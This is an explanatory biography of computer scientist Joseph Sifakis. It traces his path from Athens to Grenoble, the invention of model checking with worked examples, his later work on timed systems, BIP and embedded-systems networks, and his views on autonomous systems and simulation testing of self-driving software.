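# Joseph Sifakis: his career in computer science and his criticism of AI hype

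## How did Sifakis get from Athens to model checking in Grenoble?

Joseph Sifakis is a Greek-French computer scientist, born in Heraklion, Crete, on 26 December 1946. He shared the 2007 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with the Americans Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson for model checking, an automatic way to find design errors in hardware and software. He founded the Verimag laboratory near Grenoble, coordinated European research on embedded systems (computers that continuously interact with physical equipment, such as flight controllers) and later ran a laboratory at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. Since about 2018 he has written on autonomous systems, especially self-driving cars, and now disputes much of what AI companies say about general intelligence and safety. He makes these arguments after decades of seeking guarantees about how machines behave, work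 he began in Grenoble in the 1970s.

### Leaving Greece

Sifakis described his early years in an interview with Calude (2019), *A.M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Joseph Sifakis*. His father and grandfather traded in dried fruit. As a boy he pestered his father with questions about light bulbs and radio stations, and for a while he wanted to be an archaeologist, because his father's village lay near the ruins of Gortys, the capital of Roman Crete. He instead studied electrical engineering at the National Technical University of Athens from 1964 to 1969, and never saw a computer while he was there. The course closest to computing was control theory, the mathematics of steering a physical system.

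A group of colonels seized power in Greece in 1967. Sifakis, by his own description "a kind of opponent to the regime", wanted to go to the United States after graduating but could not get a passport for it. After waiting a year, he got one that was valid for three months and only for France, Italy and Germany. He chose France and arrived in Grenoble in August 1970 to study theoretical physics.

In Grenoble, Sifakis met Jean Kuntzmann, the director of IMAG, the local institute for informatics and applied mathematics, and within the year he had switched from physics to computing. His family was shocked, since he already had an engineering degree. Then his passport expired. Greece's military junta wanted him back for military service, but he refused and lived in France without papers for four years. Kuntzmann supervised him and wrote papers with him, and a post at the CNRS, France's national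 research organisation, gave him an income and let him settle. Kuntzmann also told his students to work out their own approach to a problem before reading the literature, advice that Sifakis followed and later gave to his own students.

### A thesis that led nowhere

Sifakis worked with Kuntzmann on models of hardware, and this work became his engineering doctorate of 1974. The idea came by analogy with the differential equations engineers use to describe how fast each quantity changes in an electromechanical system, such as a motor. A digital circuit changes in discrete steps, and its signals take only the values 0 and 1, so it is described by finite difference equations instead. Each equation gives a signal's value at the next step in terms of the signals at the current step, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

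In this arithmetic, an AND gate is the product xy, and an OR gate is x + y + xy. These products make the system nonlinear, and each tick multiplies them further. If every equation were a plain sum of signals, the system would be linear, and one could find its state after a thousand ticks by multiplying a matrix by itself. Sifakis told Calude that the approach was mathematically elegant, that it fails on even the simplest logical systems because of this nonlinearity, and that everybody has since abandoned it.

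He had also come to find the hardware work mathematically shallow, so he moved to the programming languages team, where verification was the most popular topic. Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, has a stated property, such as never reaching a dangerous state.

### Proofs by hand

In the 1970s, people verified programs by writing proofs by hand. The standard method, named after Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare, attaches to each piece of a program the claim that if condition P holds before the piece runs, and the piece finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. Axioms give the claims for single instructions, and inference rules combine them. For each loop, a person has to find an invariant, a condition that stays true after every pass. Emerson recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that people wrote 15-page papers to prove a half-page program correct.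 Clarke added that researchers typically worked with pen and paper on tricky programs of fewer than 50 lines, and that asking how such a program ran on a real computer would have been considered an insult.

Besides being long, such a proof depends, as Sifakis puts it, on how clever the person writing it is, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification. The method also checks Q after the program finishes, but an operating system, a network protocol or a circuit should never finish. When several processes run at once, their steps interleave in a different order each time, which makes errors hard to reproduce by testing.

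In 1977 Amir Pnueli, an Israeli computer scientist who later worked with Sifakis for 25 years, proposed describing such programs in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what never happens or eventually happens. With it, one can state that two processes never use the same printer at once, or that a request eventually gets an answer, without referring to the program's end. Pnueli still expected people to do the proofs by hand.

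Sifakis wanted to automate the job, so he gave up generality and restricted himself to systems with finitely many configurations. For such a system, a program can build the state graph, which lists every configuration and every step from one to another, and then search the graph to decide whether the property holds. This method is called model checking, a name that comes from logic, where a structure that makes a formula true is a "model" of the formula. In his chapter for Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008), Clarke complains that people wrongly take "model" to mean a simplified replica.

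By his own account, Sifakis's state doctorate, the higher French degree that then opened the way to a professorship, was mainly about this. When he defended it in 1979, the jury thought it was a nice piece of very mathematical theory but could not see anyone applying it, because state graphs grow so fast. One member objected, "There exists no such thing as finite-state program." Sifakis told Calude that the man was right. Real programs handle numbers and data without any fixed bound, and only a model that leaves out most of the data is finite.

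### Nine states

A small example shows how the method works and why the jury worried. Two processes share a printer. Each repeatedly cycles from idle (I) to waiting (W) to critical (C), when it is using the printer, and then back to idle. Only one process changes condition at a time. There are 3 × 3 = 9 joint states, such as WC, in which process 1 waits while process 2 prints. The system starts in II, and the property to check is that it never reaches CC.

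The search runs backwards from the collision. For any set Z of states, let pre(Z) be the states from which at least one step leads into Z, and define

f(Z) = {CC} ∪ pre(Z).

The states from which a collision is possible form the smallest set with Z = f(Z). Such a set is called a fixed point of f because applying f to it changes nothing. One can find it by starting with the empty set and applying f repeatedly. Adding states to Z never removes any from f(Z), so the sets never shrink, and in a finite graph they must eventually stop growing. The set at which they stop is the smallest fixed point. In the first case to consider, the printer has no lock.

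| Steps back from the collision | States added | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CC | 1 |
| 1 | WC, CW | 3 |
| 2 | WW, IC, CI | 6 |
| 3 | IW, WI | 8 |
| 4 | II (the start) | 9 |

After four steps the set contains the start state, so the property fails. Retracing the steps forwards gives a run that violates it: II, WI, WW, CW, CC. Clarke thinks the usefulness of such counterexamples for finding bugs is impossible to overestimate, though his own group's tools did not produce them until 1984.

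Adding a lock lets a process enter its critical state only if the other process is not in its own. This removes two steps from the graph, WC to CC and CW to CC. No step now leads into CC, so pre({CC}) is empty and the search stops immediately with a set containing only CC. The starting state is not in that set, which proves, without anyone having to invent an invariant, that the two processes can never be in their critical states at the same time, however long they run.

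Besides ruling out bad states, temporal logic can express the requirement that a waiting process always gets its turn. This time the set begins with the states in which process 1 prints (CI, CW and CC), and another state is added only if *all* steps from it lead into the set. With the lock in place, no other state qualifies. The system can go from WI to WW, then to WC and back to WI, so the lock prevents collisions but still allows starvation, in which process 2 keeps printing while process 1 waits forever. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (1983), ran this kind of check on a different two-process design, which passed. They also showed how to limit the check to fair runs, such as those in which every process keeps moving. Under that condition the printer with its lock also passes, since the only move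 open to a waiting process is to start printing.

The problem that worried the jury appears when one adds processes, because n processes have 3ⁿ joint states. The first tool that Sifakis helped develop could verify systems of up to about 20,000 states, enough for nine processes (19,683 states) but not ten (59,049). Leaving out the states that the lock makes unreachable raises the limit only to 11 processes (13,312 states), since 12 have 28,672. This exponential growth of the state graph as one adds components is called state explosion.

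The verdict is also about the graph, so it applies to the real machine only if the graph represents the machine faithfully. Sifakis discussed this in the closing part of *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), the three men's joint Turing lecture. He wrote that circuits translate almost directly into exact finite models, which probably explains why the method succeeded there first. Modeling software requires abstraction, and nobody knew how to model software together with the hardware it runs on at the same level of detail.

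### CESAR and the American twin

Sifakis calls himself stubborn, and after 1979 he looked for applications. He found them in communication protocols, the rules by which two machines exchange messages, because a good abstraction of a protocol is finite. With his student Jean-Pierre Queille he developed a tool named CESAR. The user described a system in a high-level language of communicating processes and wrote the specification as temporal formulas. CESAR translated the description into a Petri net, a kind of diagram for concurrent events, and evaluated each formula on it by computing fixed points. They demonstrated it on the alternating bit protocol, in which a sender marks its messages 0 and 1 in turn so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. Two of the operators were POT, for what is possible, and INEV, for what is inevitable, and the printer example used one of each kind.

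Queille and Sifakis presented the paper at a conference in Turin in April 1982, but the award citation dates the founding papers of all three laureates to 1981. Clarke, in his chapter for Grumberg and Veith, notes that a technical report version of the French paper had appeared in June 1981, which accounts for the difference. Clarke and Emerson had presented their paper in May 1981, at a workshop in Yorktown Heights, New York. *An example of specification and verification in CESAR*, by Fernandez, Schwartz and Sifakis, cites a paper on CESAR that Queille presented on his own at a 1981 conference on distributed computing.

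The Americans, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, reached the idea differently. Emerson was writing a thesis on deriving programs automatically from temporal formulas, a process that took exponential time. In January 1981 Clarke heard a talk on a new temporal logic and had trouble understanding its formulas. He spent hours drawing small state graphs and working out by hand which formulas were true in them, and his first guess was often wrong. He looked for an algorithm to do this, and then realised that checking a formula on a given graph was more important for verification than deriving a program from a formula.

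Clarke calls the French work and his own team's "essentially simultaneous discovery of an idea whose time was ripe", and says that he learned of Queille and Sifakis only around late 1982. Both teams used a branching-time logic, which can distinguish "on some future path" from "on every future path", and both computed fixed points. Clarke notes that Queille and Sifakis had no "until" operator, a gap he considers trivial, and that they did not analyse their algorithm's running time or handle fairness. In the Turing lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Emerson credits Queille and Sifakis with "essentially the same method", using a slightly weaker logic. *Model Checking*, Clarke's abstract for a NASA symposium, uses the softer phrase "a similar technique".

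Sifakis describes model checking as his own idea, whose foundations he had laid by 1979. When Clarke sent him a draft of the historical chapter, Sifakis replied that he and Queille had a further paper, from 1982 and 1983, which included "until" and a class of fairness properties. Clarke put the reply in a footnote and remarked that this paper cites the American one and that Sifakis could no longer explain how the two differed. The first papers seem to have been independent, since the two teams released them within about a month of each other, but independence is harder to claim for the extensions that followed.

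Both teams built on earlier research. The first French paper cites Clarke's work of the late 1970s on fixed points. Gregor Bochmann and others had been searching the state graphs of protocols since about 1978, and Bochmann told Clarke that model checking added nothing to the search itself, only a more elegant way to state properties about what eventually happens. Clarke disagrees and points to the later methods for handling huge graphs. He concedes that Pnueli's 1977 paper already contained a proof that temporal formulas are decidable for finite-state systems, in a section he does not remember reading at the time. The two teams' contribution was to combine a logic for stating properties, a practical algorithm for checking them, and a working program.

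Early model checkers could handle only small systems. The first algorithm took time proportional to the square of the number of states, and Clarke told Communications of the ACM that he doubted it could have handled a thousand. The running time of his next tool grew only in proportion to the size of the graph, and it managed about 40,000 states, the same order of magnitude as in Grenoble. In 1987 his student Kenneth McMillan saw that compact formulas could represent whole sets of states, which removed the need to list them individually. By 1990 this method could handle examples with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements went beyond 10¹²⁰. In the printer example, 10²⁰ states would mean about 42 processes. These figures apply to systems with enough regularity to compress. In the worst case, state explosion is unavoidable unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

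### The Turing Award

Model checking got a cool reception at first in both Europe and America. Emerson remembers mostly confusion and disinterest, and Clarke says that theoreticians found the idea trivial while system builders found it too theoretical. But chip makers adopted it because it suits finite circuits and doesn't need a specialist to construct proofs, and Microsoft built a checker for Windows device drivers, the programs that operate a computer's attached equipment. The Association for Computing Machinery gave Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis the 2007 Turing Award, citing their part in turning a theoretical technique into a highly effective verification technology. Queille did not share the award. Sifakis had left the verification community more than ten years earlier because he had decided that verification was not enough for complex systems.

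Most of his other honours came afterwards. The CNRS had already given him its Silver Medal in 2001. France made him a Grand Officer of the National Order of Merit in 2008 and a Commander of the Legion of Honour in 2011, and he received the Leonardo da Vinci Medal in 2012. Academia Europaea's *Joseph Sifakis* page dates his election there and his membership in the French National Academy of Engineering to 2008, and his membership in the French Academy of Sciences to 2011. The US National Academy of Sciences elected him an international member in 2024, and also lists him as a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the National Academy of Engineering and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

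## What did he build at Verimag, in the ARTIST networks and at EPFL?

By the mid-1980s, Sifakis had encouraging results from applying model checking, a team of ten researchers in Grenoble, and industrial neighbours that could use both. The companies that became Airbus and Schneider Electric were putting software into aircraft and nuclear plants. He told Calude that they wanted rigorous methods and guarantees for systems such as fly-by-wire, in which a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the wing.

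Verilog, a software company, then approached the team, and in 1993 they founded a joint laboratory, Verimag, named after Verilog and IMAG, the Grenoble institute. According to Verimag, the CNRS and Verilog formed it from an existing team, Spectre, and it has been a public research unit since 1997. Graf (2018), in *Verimag Laboratory*, dates the change to 1996. Sifakis directed the laboratory from 1993 to 2006. He counts this as 13 years in *CV in English*, and biographies that give 14 probably count both the first and last calendar years.

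### Lustre and SCADE

Verimag's best-known product is the programming language Lustre, which control engineers find familiar because it works like the block diagrams they draw. Each variable is a stream, an endless sequence with one value per tick of a clock. The operator "pre" gives a stream's value at the previous tick, and an arrow separates the first value from the later ones. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, in *Scade 6*, illustrate this with a program that smooths a signal x:

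average = x -> (x + pre x) / 2.0

If x takes the values 4, 6, 10, 10, the average takes the values 4, 5, 8, 10. The compiler checks that every value exists, is unique, and takes bounded time and memory to compute. Lustre is a synchronous language, which means the programmer treats all computation within a tick as instantaneous. Engineers check afterwards that the real machine is fast enough.

SCADE is the industrial tool developed from Lustre. Verimag and Verilog started it in the mid-1990s with support from Airbus and Merlin Gerin, a maker of control systems for nuclear plants. It added a graphical editor and, in 1999, a code generator qualified to the strictest safety standards, so engineers no longer had to check the generated code against the model.

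Paul Caspi and Nicolas Halbwachs invented Lustre, and the French Academy of Sciences gave them a prize in 2004 for their work on synchronous languages, as Verimag's *The Synchronous Language Lustre* notes. Sifakis founded and ran Verimag, the laboratory where the transfer to industry took place. But his *Short Curriculum Vitae* attributes SCADE to results "produced by Joseph Sifakis and his team" and says that it contributed drastically to the success of the Airbus A320. The A320 entered service in 1988, five years before Verimag existed, so SCADE can't have helped to build it, although Airbus did use the tool later. Sifakis was more careful when Calude asked him what he was proud of, naming the creation of Verimag but not Lustre.

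### Clocks, water tanks and games

His own research in these years dealt with timing. The state graphs of the 1980s recorded the order of events but not how long anything took. A protocol that resends a message after five seconds needs a clock, and a clock that can show any real number gives the system infinitely many states. In *Symbolic model checking for real-time systems*, Henzinger, Nicollin, Sifakis and colleagues (1992) kept the fixed-point search of model checking but ran it on formulas. A single inequality, such as "the clock shows less than 5", covers infinitely many states, so the program never has to build the graph. Kronos, a checker that Verimag distributed free to universities, represents its states with such formulas, as Verimag's *The tool Kronos* explains.

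The next step was to add quantities such as temperature and water level. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995), again co-written by Henzinger and Sifakis, defines a hybrid system as a discrete program in an analog environment. Its variables change continuously while the program stays in one location and may jump when it moves to another. In one example, a monitor has to keep the water in a tank between 1 and 12 inches. The level rises by 1 inch per second with the pump on and falls by 2 inches per second with it off. The monitor signals "off" at 10 inches and "on" at 5, and each signal takes effect after 2 seconds. If the tank starts at 1 inch with the pump on, four short formulas describe every state the system can reach.

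| Pump | Signal under way | Reachable water levels |
|---|---|---|
| On | None | 1 ≤ y ≤ 10 |
| On | "Off", sent x seconds ago | y = 10 + x, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 |
| Off | None | 5 ≤ y ≤ 12 |
| Off | "On", sent x seconds ago | y = 5 − 2x, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 |

The level stays within the range, but with no margin. With a delay of 2.1 seconds, it would rise to 12.1 inches and fall to 0.8.

Sifakis told Calude that most of the theory of model checking carries over to hybrid systems. It does, but an algorithm can no longer always settle whether a system can reach a given state. It can when every variable is a clock running at the same speed. When the rates may differ from one location to another, as in the tank, no algorithm can do this for every system, and the search may run forever. Alur and colleagues therefore give a method that forces the search to stop by using sets of states larger than the true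 ones. The system is safe if such a set contains no dangerous states, but if it contains any, the method can't determine whether the system is safe.

All of this work checks an existing controller. Sifakis also worked with Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli on computing the controller itself. Their 1995 paper, *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, treats this as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses among the actions it controls, the environment chooses the rest, and the controller wins if the required property holds whatever the environment does.

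For a set Z of states, let π(Z) be the states in which the controller has at least one command whose *every* possible outcome lies in Z. To keep the system inside a set F of safe states, start with W as the set of all states and repeatedly replace it with

F ∩ π(W)

until it stops shrinking. The states left in W are those from which the controller can win, and its strategy is to choose, in each of them, a command that cannot lead out of W. If the start state has dropped out, no controller exists, however much memory one allows it.

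The method can be applied to the earlier example of the shared printer, with a controller that can grant or refuse entry to the printer and processes that determine when to request it and when to leave. F contains every state except CC, the collision. In WC and CW, where one process prints and the other waits, the controller must refuse entry. These two refusals are enough to keep the system in F from any of the eight safe states, and they are the same as the lock previously added by hand.

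Clocks change the game, because waiting becomes a move. In the paper's own example, a runner needs e₁ seconds to reach a junction, e₂ more to reach either of two bridges and e₃ more to reach the goal, and she has to arrive in less than c seconds. Her opponent must block one of the bridges within the first d seconds. If she commits herself early, the opponent blocks the bridge she has chosen. So she waits at the junction until the block is in place, and she can be sure of winning exactly when

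max(d, e₁) + e₂ + e₃ < c.

With 4 seconds to the junction, 3 to the bridge, 2 to the goal and a blocking deadline of 6, she needs a limit above 11 seconds. Maler and colleagues say the crucial new feature of such games is that the players don't take turns, so the opponent need not wait for the player to move. They prove that the problem is solvable for timed automata, which are systems whose only continuous variables are clocks. Sifakis and others later used the same idea to construct schedulers, which decide which task a processor runs next.

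### From verification to design

Sifakis dates his break with the verification community to 1995, by which time relying on verification alone seemed to him "somehow hopeless". He used to believe that engineers start from requirements and refine them step by step into a system, but he changed his mind while working on industrial projects for flight controllers and satellites. He found that the requirements of a complex system are hard to understand, let alone formalise, and that nobody builds such a system from scratch. Aircraft and rockets keep the same computer architecture for decades because engineers know it works.

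He says his colleagues did not understand the decision. He also broke with verification less completely than he suggests. Verimag's *Publications since 1995* lists papers by him at the main verification conference in 1999, 2001 and 2009. But he did change the order of work. He now wanted correctness by construction, which means building a system from parts and rules of combination already proved to guarantee the desired properties.

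His example is the token ring. Components arranged in a circle pass around a single token, and only the component holding it may use the shared resource. As long as there is only one token and they all obey this rule, two components can never use the resource at once. This argument holds for any number of components, whereas a search of the printer's state graph triples in size with each added process. Sifakis compares such recipes to theorems that an engineer applies.

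Recipes that are harmless separately can cause a deadlock when an engineer combines them. If one makes component A wait for B and another makes B wait for A, neither component can ever proceed. Correctness by construction therefore requires a theory of how to combine recipes, and Sifakis spent much of the next two decades working on one.

### BIP: behaviour, interaction, priority

The result was BIP, a language and a set of tools for building systems from components. It is named after its three layers, behavior, interaction and priority. *Rigorous Component-Based System Design Using the BIP Framework* (Basu, Bensalem and colleagues, including Sifakis, 2011) explains the layers using a piece of software from a robot named Dala. In this software, a component called the Activity carries out a long computation, and another called the Service Controller starts the computation, monitors it and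 can cancel it.

**Behaviour.** Each component is a small automaton with named ports, which are the actions it can offer to others. The Activity offers "start", then "exec" for each stretch of computing, and finally "finish" or "fail". Ordinary C or C++ code does the computing inside a step.

**Interaction** is defined by connectors, which tie ports together. The Controller's "fail" and the Activity's "fail" happen together, and only when both are ready, so the Activity can't fail without the Controller registering it. A connector can also work as a broadcast, in which one component acts without waiting and any others that are ready join in.

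**Priority** rules choose between interactions that are possible at the same moment. In this example, "fail" ranks above "exec" and "finish", so if the Activity could either report an error or carry on as normal, it reports the error first.

This separation helps with proofs. A priority rule only chooses among steps that are already possible, so it can't bring the system to a halt. Connectors can cause such a deadlock because they make components wait for each other. The tool D-Finder looks for deadlocks without building the whole state graph. It works out conditions that always hold inside each component, adds conditions that follow from the connectors, and checks whether any stuck state satisfies them all. If none does, the system is free of deadlock. Basu and colleagues found that on classical benchmarks D-Finder can run exponentially faster than tools that analyse the system as a single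 block.

The tools translate the application software into BIP, add the constraints of the hardware, replace joint steps with messages where the components run on different processors, and then generate C code. Each transformation preserves the safety properties of the model before it.

The main test was Dala, a rover whose functional level, the modules that run its sensors and movements, contains about 500,000 lines of C. The team rebuilt this level in BIP from an existing version. Verimag's *Dala Robot* reports that they modelled eight modules and used D-Finder to check them for deadlock. They also ran BIP's engine on the real rover, where, according to *Rigorous design of robot software*, it enforced the model during operation. This is a substantial result for a working robot, but it only covers how the modules coordinate, and a module can still compute a bad route without any deadlock.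 The team also needed a verification tool to establish that the modules were free of deadlock, because building them in BIP did not guarantee it.

In October 2011 Sifakis became a full professor at EPFL in Switzerland and director of its Rigorous System Design Laboratory, where he stayed until September 2016. He had held an industrial chair endowed by Inria, the French institute for computing research, and Schneider Electric since September 2008. He continued his work on BIP at EPFL, and the laboratory developed it jointly with Verimag, according to *WebGME-BIP* (Mavridou, Sifakis and Sztipanovits, 2017). The laboratory also worked on catalogues of reusable architectures. *Robust Software Development for University-Built Satellites* describes the use of BIP for the software of small satellites.

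In 2019 he told Calude that BIP was quite important but "did not have yet the recognition of model checking, unfortunately". His general explanation is that theoreticians prefer simple settings, where papers are easier to write, while design mixes hardware, software and much else. Another likely reason is the effort BIP requires of users. A chip maker can run a model checker on a circuit it has already designed, but the Dala team had to remodel the robot's software before BIP could guarantee anything. Verimag now keeps its BIP overview, *Rigorous Design of Component-Based Systems*, in an archive section under the heading "Obsolete". Research on the framework has continued elsewhere. *Contributions to the Rigorous Design of Concurrent Component-Based Software and Systems* (Bliudze, 2024) is a thesis on BIP for a habilitation, the French qualification for supervising research, at Lille.

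### ARTIST and the Greek research council

Designing embedded systems required specialists in real-time systems, formal methods, scheduling and computer architecture, but Sifakis says that these communities were not interacting. He set out to bring them together through ARTIST, a series of European research networks that included ARTIST2 and ArtistDesign. According to Academia Europaea, ARTIST2 had 35 European teams, and its industrial partners included Thales, Airbus, Ericsson, Philips and STMicroelectronics. Graf dates ARTIST from 2002 to 2012, while Sifakis's curriculum vitae lists him as its scientific director from 2004 to 2012. The earlier start date probably includes a preparatory project.

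In 2005 the network's education group published guidelines for a graduate curriculum on embedded software and systems. ARTIST also ran a yearly school for students. Sifakis cared about education, and told Calude he is shocked that programmers don't know what a Laplace transform is, although control engineers use it all the time to analyse physical systems. He also helped to found ARTEMISIA, an association of European companies in the field. He lists ARTIST among his achievements, adding that it was "not purely scientific".

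From February 2014 to April 2016, while still at EPFL, he was president of Greece's National Council for Research and Technology, which advised the government on research policy. Greece was in a deep economic crisis, and he took the post because he felt he owed it to his home country. He thought Greek universities had very good scientists but lacked a link to the economy, and had spent decades debating whether research should be pure or applied, which he considers a false choice. He told Calude that he was not sure the government had followed the council's proposals, but that his return to Greece had inspired two books of poems about the crisis.

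## What does he mean by an autonomous system, and when would he trust one?

Correctness by construction suits machines whose surroundings engineers can describe in advance. Since about 2018, Sifakis has written mostly about machines that don't meet this condition, especially self-driving cars.

### From the thermostat to the self-driving car

In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) compares a thermostat, a driverless train shuttle, a chess robot, a football robot and a self-driving car. All five read sensors and act towards a goal without an operator, so the absence of a human doesn't distinguish them. The thermostat switches on and off at two temperatures, and its designer can write the whole controller beforehand. The chess robot has to plan during the game, but it sees the entire board and the rules never change. The football robot also has to cope with moving players and a running clock.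 The car has to deal with an unpredictable number of other road users and traffic rules that are hard to formalise, and its goals may conflict.

Sifakis calls a system autonomous if it takes over a human's role by managing many, possibly conflicting, goals in a changing environment, whereas an automated system has one or a few fixed goals. He divides an autonomous system's work into five functions: perception, reflection (keeping a model of the surroundings up to date), goal management, planning, and self-adaptation (changing goals and methods through learning and reasoning). Autonomy comes in degrees because people can perform any of these functions themselves, as a driver using cruise control does.

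His definition of autonomy has become stricter. In 2018 a machine needed only one of the five functions to count as autonomous, so even the chess robot qualified. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, require all five, with little or no human help. They have in mind future systems such as a factory delivery vehicle that must weigh an urgent, expensive delivery against a safety risk. In their view, a car that merely reaches its destination without crashing or breaking the law is still pursuing a small number of well-defined goals. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, adds that a fully autonomous machine must look after its own condition. A robotaxi in a mapped city easily meets the 2018 definition but may not meet the later ones.

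### A red light and a low battery

The 2026 architecture consists of a knowledge base and three modules that read and update it. Sifakis illustrates it with a car at a red light and, separately, with a car whose battery drops below 15%. Suppose both happen at once, while the car is taking a passenger across town.

The knowledge base records the state of the "World", meaning everything outside the car, and of the "Self", meaning the car's own hardware, software and knowledge. It also holds the car's goals. Some are invariant and must always hold, such as never colliding. Others are transient and end once the car achieves them, such as delivering the passenger. The knowledge base also lists what the car can physically do, what the law forbids, a value system for ranking outcomes, and operating conditions such as a charge of at least 15%.

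The perception module turns camera, radar and lidar data into a description of the scene. It identifies the light as red, estimates its distance, and checks that the car is approaching an intersection. If the information is consistent, the module records the red light in the World state. Otherwise it raises a warning or discards the data.

The reactive module then builds a predictive model, a tree in which the car's possible actions alternate with how its surroundings might respond. It discards the plans that physics or the law rules out, including running the light, and uses the value system to choose among the rest, preferring gentle braking to hard braking if both are safe. The module carries out only the first action of its plan, updates the World state and starts again.

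The proactive module monitors the Self. When the charge falls below 15%, it generates goals that would each fix the problem: recharge at station A, recharge at station B, or return to base. It removes any options that the car can't reach or isn't allowed to use, picks the most useful of the rest, and passes it to the reactive module as a new transient goal. The car still has to wait at the red light before driving to the charger. The value system determines whether it drops off the passenger first.

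The main difficulty is how fast the tree of actions and responses grows. If the car has three possible actions and its surroundings have four possible responses, each round multiplies the branches by 12, and five rounds give 248,832, which is another case of state explosion. Sifakis wants a planner that keeps the invariant goals true whatever the surroundings do, with the transient goals still in reach. For this he cites the game between controller and environment that he, Maler and Pnueli studied in 1995. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, can't replace such a planner, because maximising the expected reward doesn't guarantee that the system never breaks a safety rule.

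Retrieving information from the knowledge base is also an unsolved problem. Sifakis notes that language models translate plain-language requests into database queries with less than 90% accuracy. Even at 90%, ten queries in a row would all succeed only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nothing catches them, so it is more a warning about long chains of steps than a forecast. He presents the architecture as a theoretical model and describes it as a potential way to compensate for weak safety guarantees, but he doesn't prove that it works.

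### What a machine does and how it decides

Anyone watching the car can confirm that it stopped at the light, but not that it did so by applying the rule about red lights. Sifakis therefore distinguishes behavioural properties, which depend only on a system's inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which depend on how it reaches its decisions. Safety, security and usefulness are behavioural. Cognitive properties include obeying norms and choosing goals sensibly. Harel and colleagues had already given the example in 2019 of a factory vehicle that drives correctly between two posts only because it mistakes them for something else.

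He relies on testing for behavioural properties. Verification needs a model of the system, and he thinks nobody can extract a usable one from a large neural network. Tests can reveal faults but can't prove there are none. They work best when a formula can determine whether the output is right, as with a traffic rule. A person usually has to interpret a chatbot's answer.

For cognitive properties, he proposes to inspect the knowledge base, using logics of knowledge and obligation. An agent x is dishonest, for example, if it asserts a statement p that it knows to be false:

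says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

It acts irresponsibly if it performs an action a that it knows its norms N forbid:

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

If the car runs a red light, an investigator could check whether the rule was in its knowledge base. That would show whether the car ran the light because it lacked the rule or because something else outweighed it.

Current neural networks don't store their rules in a form that anyone can look up like this. In 2019 Harel and colleagues described early results on verifying and explaining them as very promising, but by 2026 Sifakis considered access to an AI system's knowledge and reasoning "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Even when a car's stored rules can be inspected, this helps only if they really control the car, and much of the car's information comes from a perception module that is itself a neural network.

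Driving examiners can't inspect a learner's mind either, but Sifakis replies that we can reasonably assume a person who passes the test understands the rules, has a model of the world and can use judgement in unforeseen situations. He sees no grounds for assuming any of this about a machine that passes. This is a good reason to test machines longer and differently from people, but a weaker reason to discount a long record of good driving.

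### The replacement test

In the Turing test, a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its conversation from a person's. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, proposes asking instead whether one system can take over a task from another. Let C be the context, such as a road network with its rules, and let C[S](t) be what system S does in test case t. P is the criterion for success. Then S₁ can replace S₂ if, for every t,

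P(t, C[S₂](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S₁](t)).

In other words, S₁ has to succeed wherever S₂ does. The Turing test is a special case in which the task is conversation and the questioner judges success. The replacement test also covers tasks that involve no words, and for driving one can state the criterion in formal logic. The test can compare groups of self-driving cars with groups of human drivers, so a traffic jam may count as a failure even if nobody crashes.

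Sifakis also argues that a machine could in principle pass the Turing test with an enormous lookup table, because a conversation of limited length allows only finitely many exchanges. Such a table could not cover driving, where positions and speeds take infinitely many values. For the same reason, nobody can run every test case, and he concedes that testers can only estimate the result.

A car can fail less often than human drivers and still not meet this definition. Suppose that human drivers fail in 10 out of 1,000 situations and a car fails in 2, but that people handle both of those without trouble. The car still can't replace the drivers. Sifakis told 吴 (Wu) in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强* (2026), an interview for the Chinese news outlet The Paper, that self-driving systems may do well in situations that people find hard and badly in ones that people find simple, which confuses and annoys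 other road users.

### Crashing autopilots on purpose

Sifakis has also tested autopilots with researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) ran four open-source programs, Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL, in a simulator. They looked for the moment at which a car switches from caution to moving ahead.

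In a typical test, the car has to cross or join a road on which others have priority. Another vehicle is approaching at the speed limit v and is still a distance xₐ from the point where the routes meet. A third vehicle is a distance x_f beyond that point. In the worst case, with the third vehicle standing still, going ahead is safe if

T ≤ xₐ / v and B ≤ x_f,

where T is the time the car needs to reach the meeting point and B is its braking distance at the speed it has by then. The team computed these limits from each autopilot's own acceleration and braking, and then varied the two distances around them. This answers the complaint that such tests demand the impossible, because the car always has a safe option, even if that option is to wait.

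Apollo's only merging accidents show how narrow the dangerous range can be. Starting from a standstill, it waited when the approaching vehicle was 85 metres away and merged safely at 95 metres. At 90 metres, with at least 90 metres clear ahead, it hesitated, pulled out just as the other vehicle arrived, and hit its side. It had merged safely with only 5 to 30 metres clear ahead.

| Scenario | Test cases | Defects | Share | Of which collisions |
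|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 16.7% | 781 |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21.5% | 403 |
| Crossing with yield signs | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50.2% | 221 |
| Crossing with traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 34.8% | 0 |
| All | 14,506 | 3,962 | 27.3% | 1,405 |

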